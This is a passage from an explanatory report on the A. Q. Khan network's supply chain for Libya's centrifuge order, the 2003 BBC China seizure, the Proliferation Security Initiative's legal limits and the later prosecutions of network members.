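The evidence about General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, is more damaging. Breivik and Toft report that two American officials separately recalled him talking about nuclear help for Iran. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, said Beg threatened in 1990 to share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short. Robert Oakley, a former ambassador, said Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding with Iran that would bring Pakistan oil and conventional weapons. Beg calls Rowen's account a lie. But he has admitted that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, and says Khan assured him they were out of date. If Beg's account is true, at least one army chief learned of a sale and did not expose it.

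Mishra, writing for an Indian defence institute, argues that Khan could not have moved equipment out of army-guarded sites without official approval. This seems right about the larger shipments, but soldiers who had orders not to open KRL's crates could have guarded them without knowing what was inside. Official advertising is stronger evidence of government approval. In July 2000 Pakistan's commerce ministry published a form for exporting nuclear goods, including enriched uranium. That November, KRL staff at an arms fair in Karachi handed out brochures for nuclear technology and said the government had approved everything on offer. Pakistani intelligence later disputed the brochures' authenticity.

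However, Khan had most of the parts for Libya's large order made abroad. David Albright, a physicist who studied the network, told Pollack that making them at KRL "would have been noticed". This is some evidence that Khan acted without approval, since he would have had little need to hide the work from people who had already approved it.

The Pakistani state's involvement may therefore have differed by customer. It seems most likely with North Korea, because the state was buying North Korean missiles through Khan's laboratory. It is fairly likely that some senior officers knew about the sales to Iran, and possible that they approved them. Libya's last order looks mostly like private business. None of this shows that Pakistan had a settled policy of selling centrifuges.

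Khan could have cleared up some of this, but Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or the United States interview him, citing national security. The IAEA could only send him written questions through Pakistani officials. Some reportedly went unanswered, and the agency could not tell how complete the replies were. The United States publicly accepted Musharraf's assurances while it needed his help in Afghanistan. In May 2006 Pakistan's foreign ministry declared the case closed. Khan died in 2021, and outside investigators still do not know who approved the shipments to North Korea, where the missing parts went or how many copies of the designs remain.

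## How did centrifuge parts travel from Malaysia through Dubai towards Libya?

Libya's last order was the most ambitious sale the Khan network attempted, and investigators have traced part of it from the raw metal to the ship. A dealer in Singapore supplied the metal, a small factory in Malaysia cut it into centrifuge parts, and trading companies in Dubai received the parts and sent them on. Most of the people who handled the parts probably did not know what they were for. The few who knew worked in places where export law did not cover what they were doing.

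### What Libya ordered

After UN sanctions stalled its 1991 deal with Khan, Libya decided in July 1995 to revive its enrichment programme. The IAEA dates Libya's renewed contact with the network to that year, but Tahir, the Dubai businessman, told Malaysian police that Libya approached Khan in 1997. He said that in Istanbul that year, he and Khan met two Libyans who asked for centrifuges. More meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai.

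Libya received its first deliveries in 1997: 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2s as samples. One lacked the coating that protects a centrifuge from the corrosive gas inside it, so it could not have enriched uranium, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Libya ordered 5,000 P-2s anyway and later raised the order to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems for a complete plant.

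The order came to roughly a million parts, at about 100 per machine. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, estimate that the finished plant could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* values the deal at $100 million. Mishra collects lower figures from Libyan officials. Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said at least $40 million, and others said more than $50 million. The figures may differ because some are sums paid and others are sums promised.

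The network also agreed to supply 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas. Libya received only three cylinders, containing about 2 tonnes, in September 2000 and February 2001. The Malaysian police report mistakenly calls this gas "enriched uranium". Uranium hexafluoride can be made from uranium of any enrichment, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (2004) records that one of the two small cylinders held natural uranium and the other held depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium.

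In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the documents appear to describe a Chinese missile warhead of about 500 kilograms, too large for Libya's Scud missiles. Libya said it never checked whether the documents were credible, which the IAEA found "surprising" given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment.

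The network divided the manufacturing among firms outside Pakistan. The IAEA lists 13 countries that components and equipment came through. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and motor housings went from Switzerland to Turkey to have the motors fitted. A South African company built equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it out. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a company in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, had the contract for 14 types of aluminium part, about 15 per cent of the components Libya wanted.

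### Aluminium from Singapore

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tubes and bars from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar, a German metal dealer, according to Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). The subsidiary had obtained the metal from suppliers and brokers in Europe and Russia. The police named two common grades and said neither was a controlled item. If that is correct, nobody in Germany, Singapore or Malaysia had a reason to ask for a licence.

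This seems right for the common grades, but SCOPE was also buying other metal. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a June 2002 invoice that lists high-strength aluminium tubes for P-1 rotors. A second Malaysian company, near SCOPE, made the rotors. The tubes were on the dual-use lists, and exporters usually needed a licence to sell them. It is unclear whether anyone applied for one.

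Bikar's staff handled the business by ordinary fax. In March 2002 they asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of a batch of Russian tubes was of poor quality, and SCOPE had sent them 15 drawings showing the faults. People who believed they were supplying a secret weapons programme would probably have been more careful about what they wrote, so the faxes fit the view that Bikar thought this was normal trade, but they don't prove it.

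The Malaysian police argued that if the metal had been controlled, Bikar should have reported the sale to the German government. The argument was convenient for Malaysia, because the aluminium became centrifuge parts only after it reached Shah Alam.

### The factory in Shah Alam

SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff. The son of Malaysia's prime minister controlled its parent company, Scomi, which served the oil industry, according to the Mail & Guardian's *‘I was framed’* (2004). This link to the prime minister is a reason for some caution about the police report, which cleared SCOPE of breaking any law.

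Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he changed his mind and offered the Malaysian company a business plan for making oil and gas components. The company had no factory until that year, so the network helped equip one. The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his son Marco arranged the purchase of machine tools from Britain and France. The police found a note from March 2001, allegedly signed by the British trader Peter Griffin, recommending a British machine of the kind SCOPE later installed.

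Another of Friedrich Tinner's sons, Urs, ran the technical side. The police say he became a full-time consultant in April 2002, although a Bikar delivery note from November 2001 already lists him as the contact. SCOPE's staff thought he was conscientious. Whenever they finished a component, he took back the drawings and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He left in October 2003, taking his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

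The staff believed they were making parts for the petroleum industry in Dubai. According to the police, only Tahir and Urs Tinner knew of any plan to send the parts to Libya. The management could have asked more questions about a customer who would not let the factory keep its own drawings. But Albright and Hinderstein point out that firms in such countries had little reason to check a cover story, since they faced no real threat of punishment if it was false.

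Malaysian law would not have required them to check, because the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such components. Malaysia belonged to the NPT but not to the NSG, and it had not signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights to information and inspection. Parts made specially for centrifuges were on the suppliers' trigger lists, so a British or German manufacturer would probably have needed a licence to export them. The suppliers' rules did not cover the aluminium until it was made into these parts in Malaysia, where the rules did not apply.

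Membership of the NSG might not have stopped the exports. South Africa and Turkey were members, and workshops in both made equipment for the same order. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership even helped the network there, because firms in member states could import sensitive goods from other members with almost no checks on their final use.

OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which reproduces part of a newspaper investigation, reports that the CIA had penetrated the SCOPE factory by August 2003, when workers loaded the last containers. Some accounts say Urs Tinner was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003. Tinner has said he falsified some of the components. The Institute for Science and International Security doubts that he was doing this in March 2002, when he had faulty tubes reported to Bikar.

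The CIA and Britain's MI6 first approached Malaysia's police about the case on 10 November 2003, five weeks after Italian authorities seized the cargo. The final shipment therefore left Malaysia partly because the governments that knew about it chose to watch it rather than stop it. That choice could explain the earlier shipments only if the CIA had been inside the factory for longer than these accounts establish.

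### The companies in Dubai

Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent its parts in four shipments to Aryash Trading, a company in Dubai. The whole order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.5 million.

The police also found a delivery note dated 1 August 2002 and addressed to another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. That consignment went to a third company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Urs Tinner's instructions. The note is dated four months before the first of the four shipments, so it may be for a separate delivery.

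Griffin had founded Gulf Technical Industries, and his son Paul ran it. Scomi's executives said Tahir had told them he represented Gulf Technical, according to the Taipei Times (2004). American and British investigators said Gulf Technical had put the seized parts on the ship. Paul Griffin denied all of it, telling reporters that he had never bought anything from Malaysia, that he knew Tahir from buying computers from him, and that somebody had framed the company. The delivery note does not settle the dispute. Gulf Technical may have helped to disguise the order, but since the goods went somewhere else, Tahir could also have used its name without its knowledge.

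Tahir's own business was SMB, a computer company. According to Dubai's records, it dates from 1981, and Tahir held 49 per cent while an Emirati citizen held the other 51 per cent, as the law required. President George W. Bush (2004), in *Remarks at the National Defense University*, said Tahir had used SMB Computers as a front for moving centrifuge parts and laundering money. Tahir's brother, who managed the group, replied that it sold only computers and that Tahir had no share or role in it. But the Malaysian police described Tahir as the group's managing director and co-owner. A Scomi executive said she had never heard of SMB Computers, so if it was a front, it was not the one SCOPE dealt with.

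The network also used shell companies. A former colleague of Khan's told Time that Khan would set up dozens of them for a shipment, each no more than "a fax machine and an empty office", and close them once the deal was over.

According to Albright and Hinderstein, a workshop filling part of the Libyan order would usually send its product to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, a document stating who will use the goods and for what. Network members there repackaged the goods and sent them to Libya. They relabelled SCOPE's last shipment "used machinery" and moved it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship. The ship's manifest listed five 40-foot containers of used machine parts. The wooden boxes inside still had SCOPE's logo on them, so the network apparently did not expect anybody to open the containers.

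The shipowner called the shipment "a regular container transport from Dubai to Libya", and investigators reportedly cleared the company of suspicion. American and British intelligence officers had followed the parts to Dubai and watched the transfer. Emirati customs officers would have needed that intelligence, or a lucky inspection, to know anything was wrong.

### Why Dubai?

Khan's agents had been using Dubai since the late 1970s, when they were still buying for Pakistan. Its main attraction was that re-exporting nuclear equipment was not a strategic-export offence there. When a Washington law firm asked about Emirati export controls in 1992, the American embassy replied that it knew of none. Wisconsin Project's *Dubai*, written in the mid-1990s by an American group that campaigns for stricter controls, quotes an American official who said the smuggling the Emirates tried to stop was of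 stolen cars, drugs and art. The United Arab Emirates joined the NPT in 1995 but stayed outside the NSG. It had no law controlling exports and re-exports of strategic goods until August 2007, almost four years after the BBC China sailed.

Smugglers could also hide a few containers among Dubai's enormous legitimate trade. In the mid-1990s Dubai re-exported up to 70 per cent of its imports, and almost half of these re-exports went to Iran. A crate of machine parts that arrived from Malaysia and left for North Africa a few weeks later was normal business there, though it might have looked odd in most ports. The port could also clear sea cargo and load it onto an aircraft within four hours.

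Setting up a company was easy in the free zones, where foreigners could own a business outright. The usual rule that gave an Emirati partner 51 per cent of SMB did not apply there. According to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*, Jebel Ali, the largest zone, offered freedom from import and export duties and from personal and corporate tax from 1985. These terms were meant to attract trade, and mostly did, but they also made it cheap to create a consignee for a single deal. As late as 2020, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Dubai's Role in Facilitating Corruption and Global Illicit Financial Flows* described minimal oversight in the emirate's thirty or so free zones.

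Sellers elsewhere benefited from shipping through Dubai because it broke the paper trail. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project called this "automatic deniability" in *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (The New York Times, 2004). Malaysian police defended SCOPE largely on the grounds that every document they found ended in Dubai. Milhollin and Motz also describe a 1982 case in which the German broker Alfred Hempel sent 70 tons of Chinese heavy water to Dubai. After it was relabelled, 60 tons went to India and the rest to Argentina. Hempel died in 1989 without being convicted.

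Dubai's officials sometimes helped foreign governments. The head of customs said in the mid-1990s that he had recently worked on two large operations against sensitive chemicals, and an American official called his officers professional and very willing to act on tips. But this cooperation depended on tips and goodwill, and it was unreliable. In 2003, despite US protests, customs officials let a shipment of 66 American electrical switches go on to a businessman in Pakistan. Switches of this kind can be used to detonate nuclear weapons.

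### What the boxes held

The Malaysian police published an inventory of the parts in the five containers. The last column of this table compares the quantity of each part with Libya's order for 10,000 machines, assuming a machine needs one of each.

| Part | Number seized | Share of 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | 2,208 | 22% |
| Molecular pump | 2,208 | 22% |
| Crash ring | 2,208 | 22% |
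| Top end | 1,680 | 17% |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 | 11% |
| Top spacer | 608 | 6% |
| Clamp holder | 400 | 4% |
| Flange | 4,525 | 45% |
| Positioner | 10,549 | 105% |

Each centrifuge has one outer casing, so the casings are the best guide to how much of the order the boxes held. There were enough for 2,208 machines, or 22 per cent of the order. The matching numbers of pumps and crash rings suggest that the network was sending some parts in sets. The percentages assume one of each part per machine. A machine may need more than one flange or positioner, in which case the percentages for those parts are too high.

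The cargo contained 25,442 parts, about 2.5 per cent of the million that Libya needed, and covered only nine of the roughly 100 types. SCOPE's share of Libya's order was about 150,000 parts, so the cargo held around a sixth of that share. Much of SCOPE's earlier output had probably arrived already, because P-2 components began reaching Libya in large quantities in December 2002.

Besides the five containers, the network had centrifuge parts from Turkey on the ship. A container of P-2 components that the authorities missed reached Libya in March 2004. Tahir said the ship was also carrying a consignment of aluminium castings and a dynamo.

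### Could an inspector have recognised the parts?

Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at the country's Atomic Energy Licensing Board and its nuclear research institute. The specialists could not confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge. The board wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components", and that nobody could identify the device without seeing much more of the assembly.

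Time reported that American officials disagreed and insisted the parts had no use except in uranium enrichment. Malaysia had an interest in showing that its company was innocent, and the United States in showing that it had stopped something dangerous. The Americans were right about what the parts were for, but they knew about the network, while the Malaysians had only pictures of separate pieces of aluminium. The Malaysians' difficulty in identifying the parts' purpose seems believable, and it matters because a Malaysian customs officer would probably have asked the licensing board for advice.

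A catch-all control, which can require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use, would have given Malaysia legal grounds to stop the shipments. It might not have made much difference in practice, because someone would still have had to tell the Malaysian government about the network. SCOPE's managers said they suspected nothing, Tahir and Tinner would not have reported themselves, and the officials most likely to be consulted could not recognise the goods.

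### Rotors and Machine Shop 1001

None of the seized parts rotated, and the IAEA found that Libya never received any rotating parts for its 10,000 P-2s. The police stressed this in SCOPE's defence, adding that the factory lacked the skill to make rotating parts. A P-2's rotor is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and is much harder to make than an aluminium casing. The South African company Tradefin tried to make P-2 rotors for the network and failed.

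The network may have planned for Libya to make the difficult parts itself. In late 2001 Libya acquired a precision workshop, known as Project Machine Shop 1001, and set it up at Janzour, near Tripoli. Most of the equipment came from or through Spain and Italy, and it also travelled through Dubai. Tahir alleged that Peter Griffin had drawn up the plans, supplied a lathe and an Italian furnace, and twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to take courses in Spain. Griffin denies planning the workshop. Tahir also said that Gotthard Lerch, the German engineer, had tried and failed to get pipes for it from South Africa, although Libya had already paid.

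Albright and Hinderstein think the workshop originally had a more modest purpose, which was to let Libya replace broken centrifuges or add new ones after the network had delivered the first 10,000. If the network could not find a manufacturer for some component, the workshop might have had to make that too. Tahir similarly said the workshop was meant to make components that Libya could not get from abroad.

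Making the rotors in Libya would have been difficult. Libya told the IAEA that foreign experts had trained its staff in computerised machining, welding and heat treatment, but had given them no practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. When inspectors arrived in January 2004, they found the P-2 parts still in unopened boxes.

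## What did the BBC China seizure and the Proliferation Security Initiative achieve?

On 4 October 2003, Italian and American officials seized five containers of centrifuge parts from the BBC China at Taranto, a port in southern Italy. Eleven weeks later, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme. The seizure probably hastened that decision, although it removed only a small part of what Libya had ordered. American officials gave much of the credit for both events to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a voluntary arrangement for stopping weapons-related shipments that President Bush had announced in May 2003, but the PSI probably had little to do with the seizure.

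### The missiles on the So San

The PSI followed an embarrassing failure. On 9 December 2002, a Spanish frigate stopped the So San, a freighter registered in Cambodia, in the Arabian Sea. The boarding party searched under sacks of cement and found 15 short-range North Korean missiles with conventional warheads, as well as 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket engines. Ahlström (2005) recounts in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that Spain handed the ship to the United States, which began escorting it towards the US base at Diego Garcia. Yemen then protested that it had bought the missiles and wanted them back.

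On 11 December the United States let the ship go. The White House spokesman said there was authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize" the missiles. Spanish officials were puzzled because they thought the omission of the missiles and the acid from the manifest was reason enough to hold the ship. North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded compensation. The day before the release, the White House had published a strategy that called interdiction (stopping and searching shipments in transit) a critical part of its policy on weapons of mass destruction.

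The boarding was probably lawful, since any navy may check a merchant ship that shows no nationality, although accounts differ on whether the So San was flying a flag. The cargo was the harder problem. North Korea had not joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the suppliers' group for missiles, and no law stopped Yemen from buying the missiles, so a wider right to board ships would not have helped.

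### What the members promise

Bush announced the PSI in Krakow on 31 May 2003, saying that countries needed "the means and authority" to seize such cargoes. Ten countries joined the United States at the start: Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. In Paris that September they agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles. Under it, each participating state undertakes to:

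- take effective measures to stop transfers of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials "to and from states and non-state actors of proliferation concern";
- exchange information about suspect shipments quickly;
- strengthen its own laws, and work to strengthen international law;
- take specific actions, such as searching suspect ships that fly its flag or enter its waters, and seriously consider letting other states board its ships.

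The participants did not say which countries were "of proliferation concern". They agreed to act only as far as their own laws and international law allowed, and the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* describes the principles as non-binding. American officials often called the PSI "an activity, not an organization", and it has no secretariat. It gave governments no new authority, but it made them more likely to have the means to act, through shared intelligence, joint exercises and known contacts.

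### Who may board a ship?

The limit matters most far from land, because a coastal state's powers shrink with distance from its shore (Persbo and Davis, *Sailing Into Uncharted Waters*, 2004).

| Where the ship is | Who may stop and search it |
|---|---|
| A port or other internal waters | The coastal state |
| The territorial sea, up to 12 miles out | Usually the coastal state, if it has made the trade a crime; otherwise foreign ships have a right of innocent passage |
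| The contiguous zone, just beyond | The coastal state, if the cargo breaks its customs laws and is going to or from its land |
| The exclusive economic zone, up to 200 miles out, and the high seas | The flag state, or another state with its permission; any state, if the ship shows no nationality |

The flag state is the country where the owner has registered the ship, which need not be the owner's own country. The Arms Control Association explains that many owners choose a "flag of convenience", a registry with lower fees or looser rules. A government that wants to search such a ship in international waters may therefore have to ask permission from a small country that has no other connection with the voyage.

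John Bolton, the under secretary of state who promoted the PSI, claimed wider powers for its participants. According to Chamberlain (2003), in *Interdiction Under the Proliferation Security Initiative*, he told an Australian newspaper in July 2003 that they could act against ships flying flags of convenience, or in self-defence. The claim about flags of convenience has little basis, because under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea a ship has the nationality of whatever flag it is entitled to fly, including a flag of convenience. The self-defence claim is hard to apply to a few boxes of machine parts, and Persbo and Davis thought it would be extremely difficult to show that any single shipment was an imminent threat.

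*Interdict WMD Smugglers at Sea* (2004), published in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*, argued that the PSI states should stop ships without consent if necessary. It compared them to Britain, which in 1839 authorised its navy to seize slave ships under the Portuguese flag after Portugal had refused to sign a treaty. The comparison is fair, since the law of the sea eventually came to cover the slave trade. But the United States relies on free passage for its own warships, and if it had boarded ships without consent, it could not easily have objected to other countries boarding ships they considered dangerous. China said it would veto any UN resolution that allowed naval interdiction, and Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in April 2004, did not give states that power.

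The United States instead tried to arrange consent in advance through bilateral ship-boarding agreements. According to the U.S. State Department, these let either country ask the other to confirm a suspect ship's nationality and to authorise a boarding, a search and possibly detention. They were modelled on older agreements against drug smuggling. Liberia signed in February 2004, Panama in May and the Marshall Islands later that year. FreightWaves reported that the State Department then said more than half of the world's commercial shipping, by tonnage, was subject to rapid consent procedures.

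These agreements are probably the most useful legal result of the PSI, because signing up three large registries covered so many ships. They speed up the flag state's decision but do not replace it. They also depend on American bargaining power. Liberia was an unusually easy case, because the United States had just backed a ceasefire in its civil war and a company in Virginia managed its ship registry.

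States still normally ask the flag state for permission before boarding a ship. In December 2025 the United States obtained Panama's permission before boarding the Centuries, a tanker carrying Venezuelan oil to China, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Protests U.S. Seizures of Venezuela-Linked Tankers* (2025). That was an oil-sanctions case, not a PSI operation, but it raised the same question of flag-state consent.

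### The diversion to Taranto

By 2003 Western intelligence services had informants inside the Khan network, as RUSI notes, and had followed the parts from the Malaysian factory to Dubai. In late September they found that the parts were on the BBC China, a freighter bound for Libya. They told the German government, which contacted the ship's owner, the German firm BBC Chartering & Logistic.

The company agreed to send the ship to Italy. The ship had already passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya. An American warship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). RUSI cites an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. American military trucks then took the five containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The public heard nothing until the *Wall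 Street Journal* reported the seizure at the end of December.

The BBC China was very probably flagged in Antigua and Barbuda when it reached Taranto, though accounts differ. RUSI calls the ship German-flagged, but the U.S. Naval Institute describes it as German-owned and registered in Antigua and Barbuda. MarineLink's *USCG Investigates Vessel in Hawaii* (2004), a trade-press item about an unrelated inspection four months later, also gives the flag as Antigua and Barbuda's. The owner could have changed the registration between the seizure and that inspection, but there is no sign of that.

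If so, only the flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, could have authorised a search on the high seas, not Germany. Antigua and Barbuda did not sign a boarding agreement with the United States until April 2010, according to ZIZ Online's *U.S. and Antigua Sign Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement* (2010). Diverting the ship to an Italian port avoided this problem because Italy could search it there under its own law, without the flag state's permission.

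In 2003, asking shipowners to cooperate could reach more ships than asking flag states. The U.S. Naval Institute counted 11,893 merchant ships, about two-fifths of the world total, in the fleets owned by seven of the PSI countries. Only 3,261 ships in the largest national registries flew a PSI country's flag, even counting the Marshall Islands' ships as American. But this method works only if the owner is willing to help, and a North Korean shipping company would have been very unlikely to divert a ship to Taranto at Germany's request.

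### Was it a PSI operation?

American officials repeatedly credited the PSI with the BBC China seizure. On the day the seizure became public, a State Department spokesman called it proof that the PSI was "robust". Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. Bolton made the same claim several times that year.

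John Wolf, the assistant secretary in charge at the time, told Boese in May 2005 that the BBC China operation was "separate" from the PSI and had come out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network (*Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*). A foreign official told Boese it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation".

On 27 May 2005, Rice called the seizure "a very important success" of the PSI and wrongly said that the cargo had come from North Korea. On 31 May she said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Kerr (2005), in *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills*, notes that the Arms Control Association, where he and Boese worked, had issued a statement that day disputing her earlier claim. The department's spokesman explained that officials did not want to describe the seizure as "solely a matter of" the PSI, which had been at an early stage.

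Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, instead defended the PSI by saying that it was impossible to tell whether an operation involving several PSI countries was a PSI operation, and that the government would count any such success as a success for the PSI. He had a point, since the PSI has no headquarters or budget line, and there is no obvious way to identify an operation as its own. But by his test, the government could credit the PSI with anything its participants did together, including things they would have done anyway.

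Germany and Italy probably would have helped stop the BBC China without the PSI. Both were close American allies, and Germany had stopped weapons shipments in transit before the PSI existed. Countries outside the PSI could also seize cargo in port. India, which has never endorsed the PSI, seized cargo from a North Korean ship, the Ku Wol San, in 1999. The intelligence on Khan predated the PSI by years, and Italy already had the power to search the ship at Taranto before Bush's speech. The PSI may still have made the telephone calls a little easier, because German and Italian officials had spent the summer discussing this kind of case with the Americans.

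Wolf is also more convincing than most critics because he supported the PSI. He called it "very important" if governments made it work, and thought it raised smugglers' costs and left them fewer routes.

### Did the seizure make Libya disarm?

Libya renounced its weapons of mass destruction on 19 December 2003. Bolton said the BBC China seizure had played "a major, perhaps dispositive role". Other officials more cautiously called it a factor.

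Libya had already been in secret talks with the United States and Britain for about six months, so the seizure cannot have started the process, but it may well have sped it up. According to American officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, Libya had not given a date for intelligence officers to visit its weapons sites before the seizure. Within two weeks of the seizure, American and British inspectors were in the country.

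The parts would have mattered in the talks because, until October, Libya could have offered to give up its chemical weapons, which the United States already knew about, and kept quiet about the centrifuges. American and British negotiators could not easily have challenged this omission without exposing their informants. Once the containers were in a warehouse, the negotiators could show Libya what they knew and let it assume they had learned it from the ship. An American official told reporters that Libya "saw how much we knew".

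The timing in this account comes from officials who wanted to show that interdiction worked, and some of their other details were doubtful. They valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, although the Malaysian factory's whole order was worth about $3.5 million. They also insisted that the shipment had not come from Pakistan, which was true of the parts but misleading about the seller. Libya may have been about to agree to a visit anyway.

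Muammar Gaddafi had other reasons to settle. The UN had lifted its sanctions on Libya in September 2003, but American sanctions remained, and he wanted them lifted too. The talks had also begun around the time of the invasion of Iraq, which American leaders had justified by the weapons they believed Saddam Hussein was hiding. Libya was also not giving up much, because it did not yet have the rotors it needed to build the plant.

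Libya would probably have reached some agreement without the seizure, but it might have taken longer to let inspectors in and might have tried to keep the nuclear programme out of the deal. Seizing the five containers therefore seems to have achieved something substantial, though less than Bolton claimed.

### What still got through

The seizure did little to reduce Libya's supplies. It intercepted only a small fraction of what Libya had ordered, and nobody had stopped the Malaysian factory's three earlier shipments.

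Another container of P-2 parts arrived in Libya in March 2004, while IAEA inspectors were working there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) records in a footnote that the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the BBC China. Libya reported the container to the agency, and it was soon being shipped out of the country. An expert quoted in a Reuters story in Business Recorder said the parts had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai.

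It is less clear how the container was missed. IAEA officials said it was on the BBC China, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA*, and the Mail & Guardian reported that the ship carried it on to Libya after the Italians released the ship. That account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the ship was less than two days from Libya in early October, but the container took another five months to arrive. By mid-February the ship was in Honolulu, on its way to Oregon. If the container was on board at Taranto, it was most likely unloaded somewhere else and taken to Libya on another ship.

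David Albright called the delivery an example of the "failure of export controls". It also shows how much interdiction depends on intelligence. The officials at Taranto knew which five containers to ask for, but apparently nobody had told them about a sixth. Kerr noted that officials who boasted about the seizure tended not to mention the sixth container.

Libya told the IAEA that it had not received some of the centrifuge parts it had ordered. A State Department official suggested three explanations to Arms Control Today: the network had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the supplier, or somebody else had them. A diplomat told Reuters that further orders might still be on their way.

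Libya's own change of policy stopped the largest known delivery, and so kept out far more equipment than the search at Taranto did. Libyan engineers had travelled to another African country to study this delivery, a complete set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 centrifuges. The IAEA reported that the equipment was apparently meant for Libya, but that the suppliers did not send it because of the policy change.

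### The PSI since then

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 116 states, up from 11 at the start. They include Libya, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, and Antigua and Barbuda, which all had some part in the BBC China's voyage, and Yemen and Cambodia, which were involved in the So San affair. China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are not on the list, and neither is Russia, although it joined the core group in 2004. Egypt, which controls the Suez Canal, and South Africa, where a company made equipment for Libya, are also missing.

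A government can join simply by endorsing the principles, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how much the endorsers do. A group of 21 countries, the Operational Experts Group, does most of the planning. The main visible activity is training. The Australian Department of Defence's *APER Joint Statement* (2025) reports that experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo in December 2025 for an exercise called Pacific Shield. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces practised at sea, and Japanese customs officers and police in port. France hosted another exercise that month, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases*, and New Zealand announced that it would host one in 2026.

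It is much harder to find out what the PSI has stopped. In May 2005 Rice said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, some involving Iran, but she gave no details. GAO's *Nonproliferation*, a review by Congress's auditors covering the years to 2008, found that no American agency had set indicators to measure the PSI's results. Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* is more favorable and credits the PSI with improving interdiction by creating an expectation of cooperation. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because governments keep most operations secret.

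Late in 2025, the United States intercepted a ship carrying Chinese-made spectrometers and gyroscopes to Iran, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran*. These dual-use items can make guided missiles more accurate. Here too, American forces might have stopped the ship whether or not the PSI existed.

Since the So San, the law on seizing cargo has changed mostly through Security Council resolutions on North Korea and Iran, which now provide for the interdiction, seizure and disposal of prohibited goods. In the Tokyo statement, which AIDN's *APER Joint Statement* (2025) reproduces in full, the participants promised to enforce these resolutions. A North Korean missile shipment like the one in 2002 would now fall under them. Where no such resolution applies, a navy could still find hidden missiles and have to let them go.

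## What happened to the sellers, and how did the law change?

Albright and Rietz estimate in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the Khan network had more than 50 key members. Courts in three countries convicted six of the more important members over the Libyan order. All six made plea bargains, so no court heard the full evidence, and none of the six went back to prison after the verdict.

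| Person | Country | Outcome | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | Convicted 2012, 50 months | About 50 months, all before trial |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | Convicted 2012, 41 months | About 41 months, all before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Convicted 2012, two years suspended | Five months |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Convicted 2008, five and a half years | About two years |
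| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | Convicted 2007, 18 years suspended | None under the sentence; three years' correctional supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Convicted 2008, 13 years suspended | None under the sentence |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Never charged | Four years |
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardoned 2004 | Several years' house arrest |

### The Tinners and the destroyed files

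Swiss prosecutors opened a case against Urs and Marco Tinner in October 2004 and added their father, Friedrich, in August 2005. They charged all three with promoting the manufacture of nuclear weapons, which carries up to ten years in prison under Switzerland's War Material Act. The judgment of the Swiss Federal Criminal Court (2012) lists thirteen kinds of help, including equipping the Malaysian factory, training mechanics in Dubai and making 1,382 valves.

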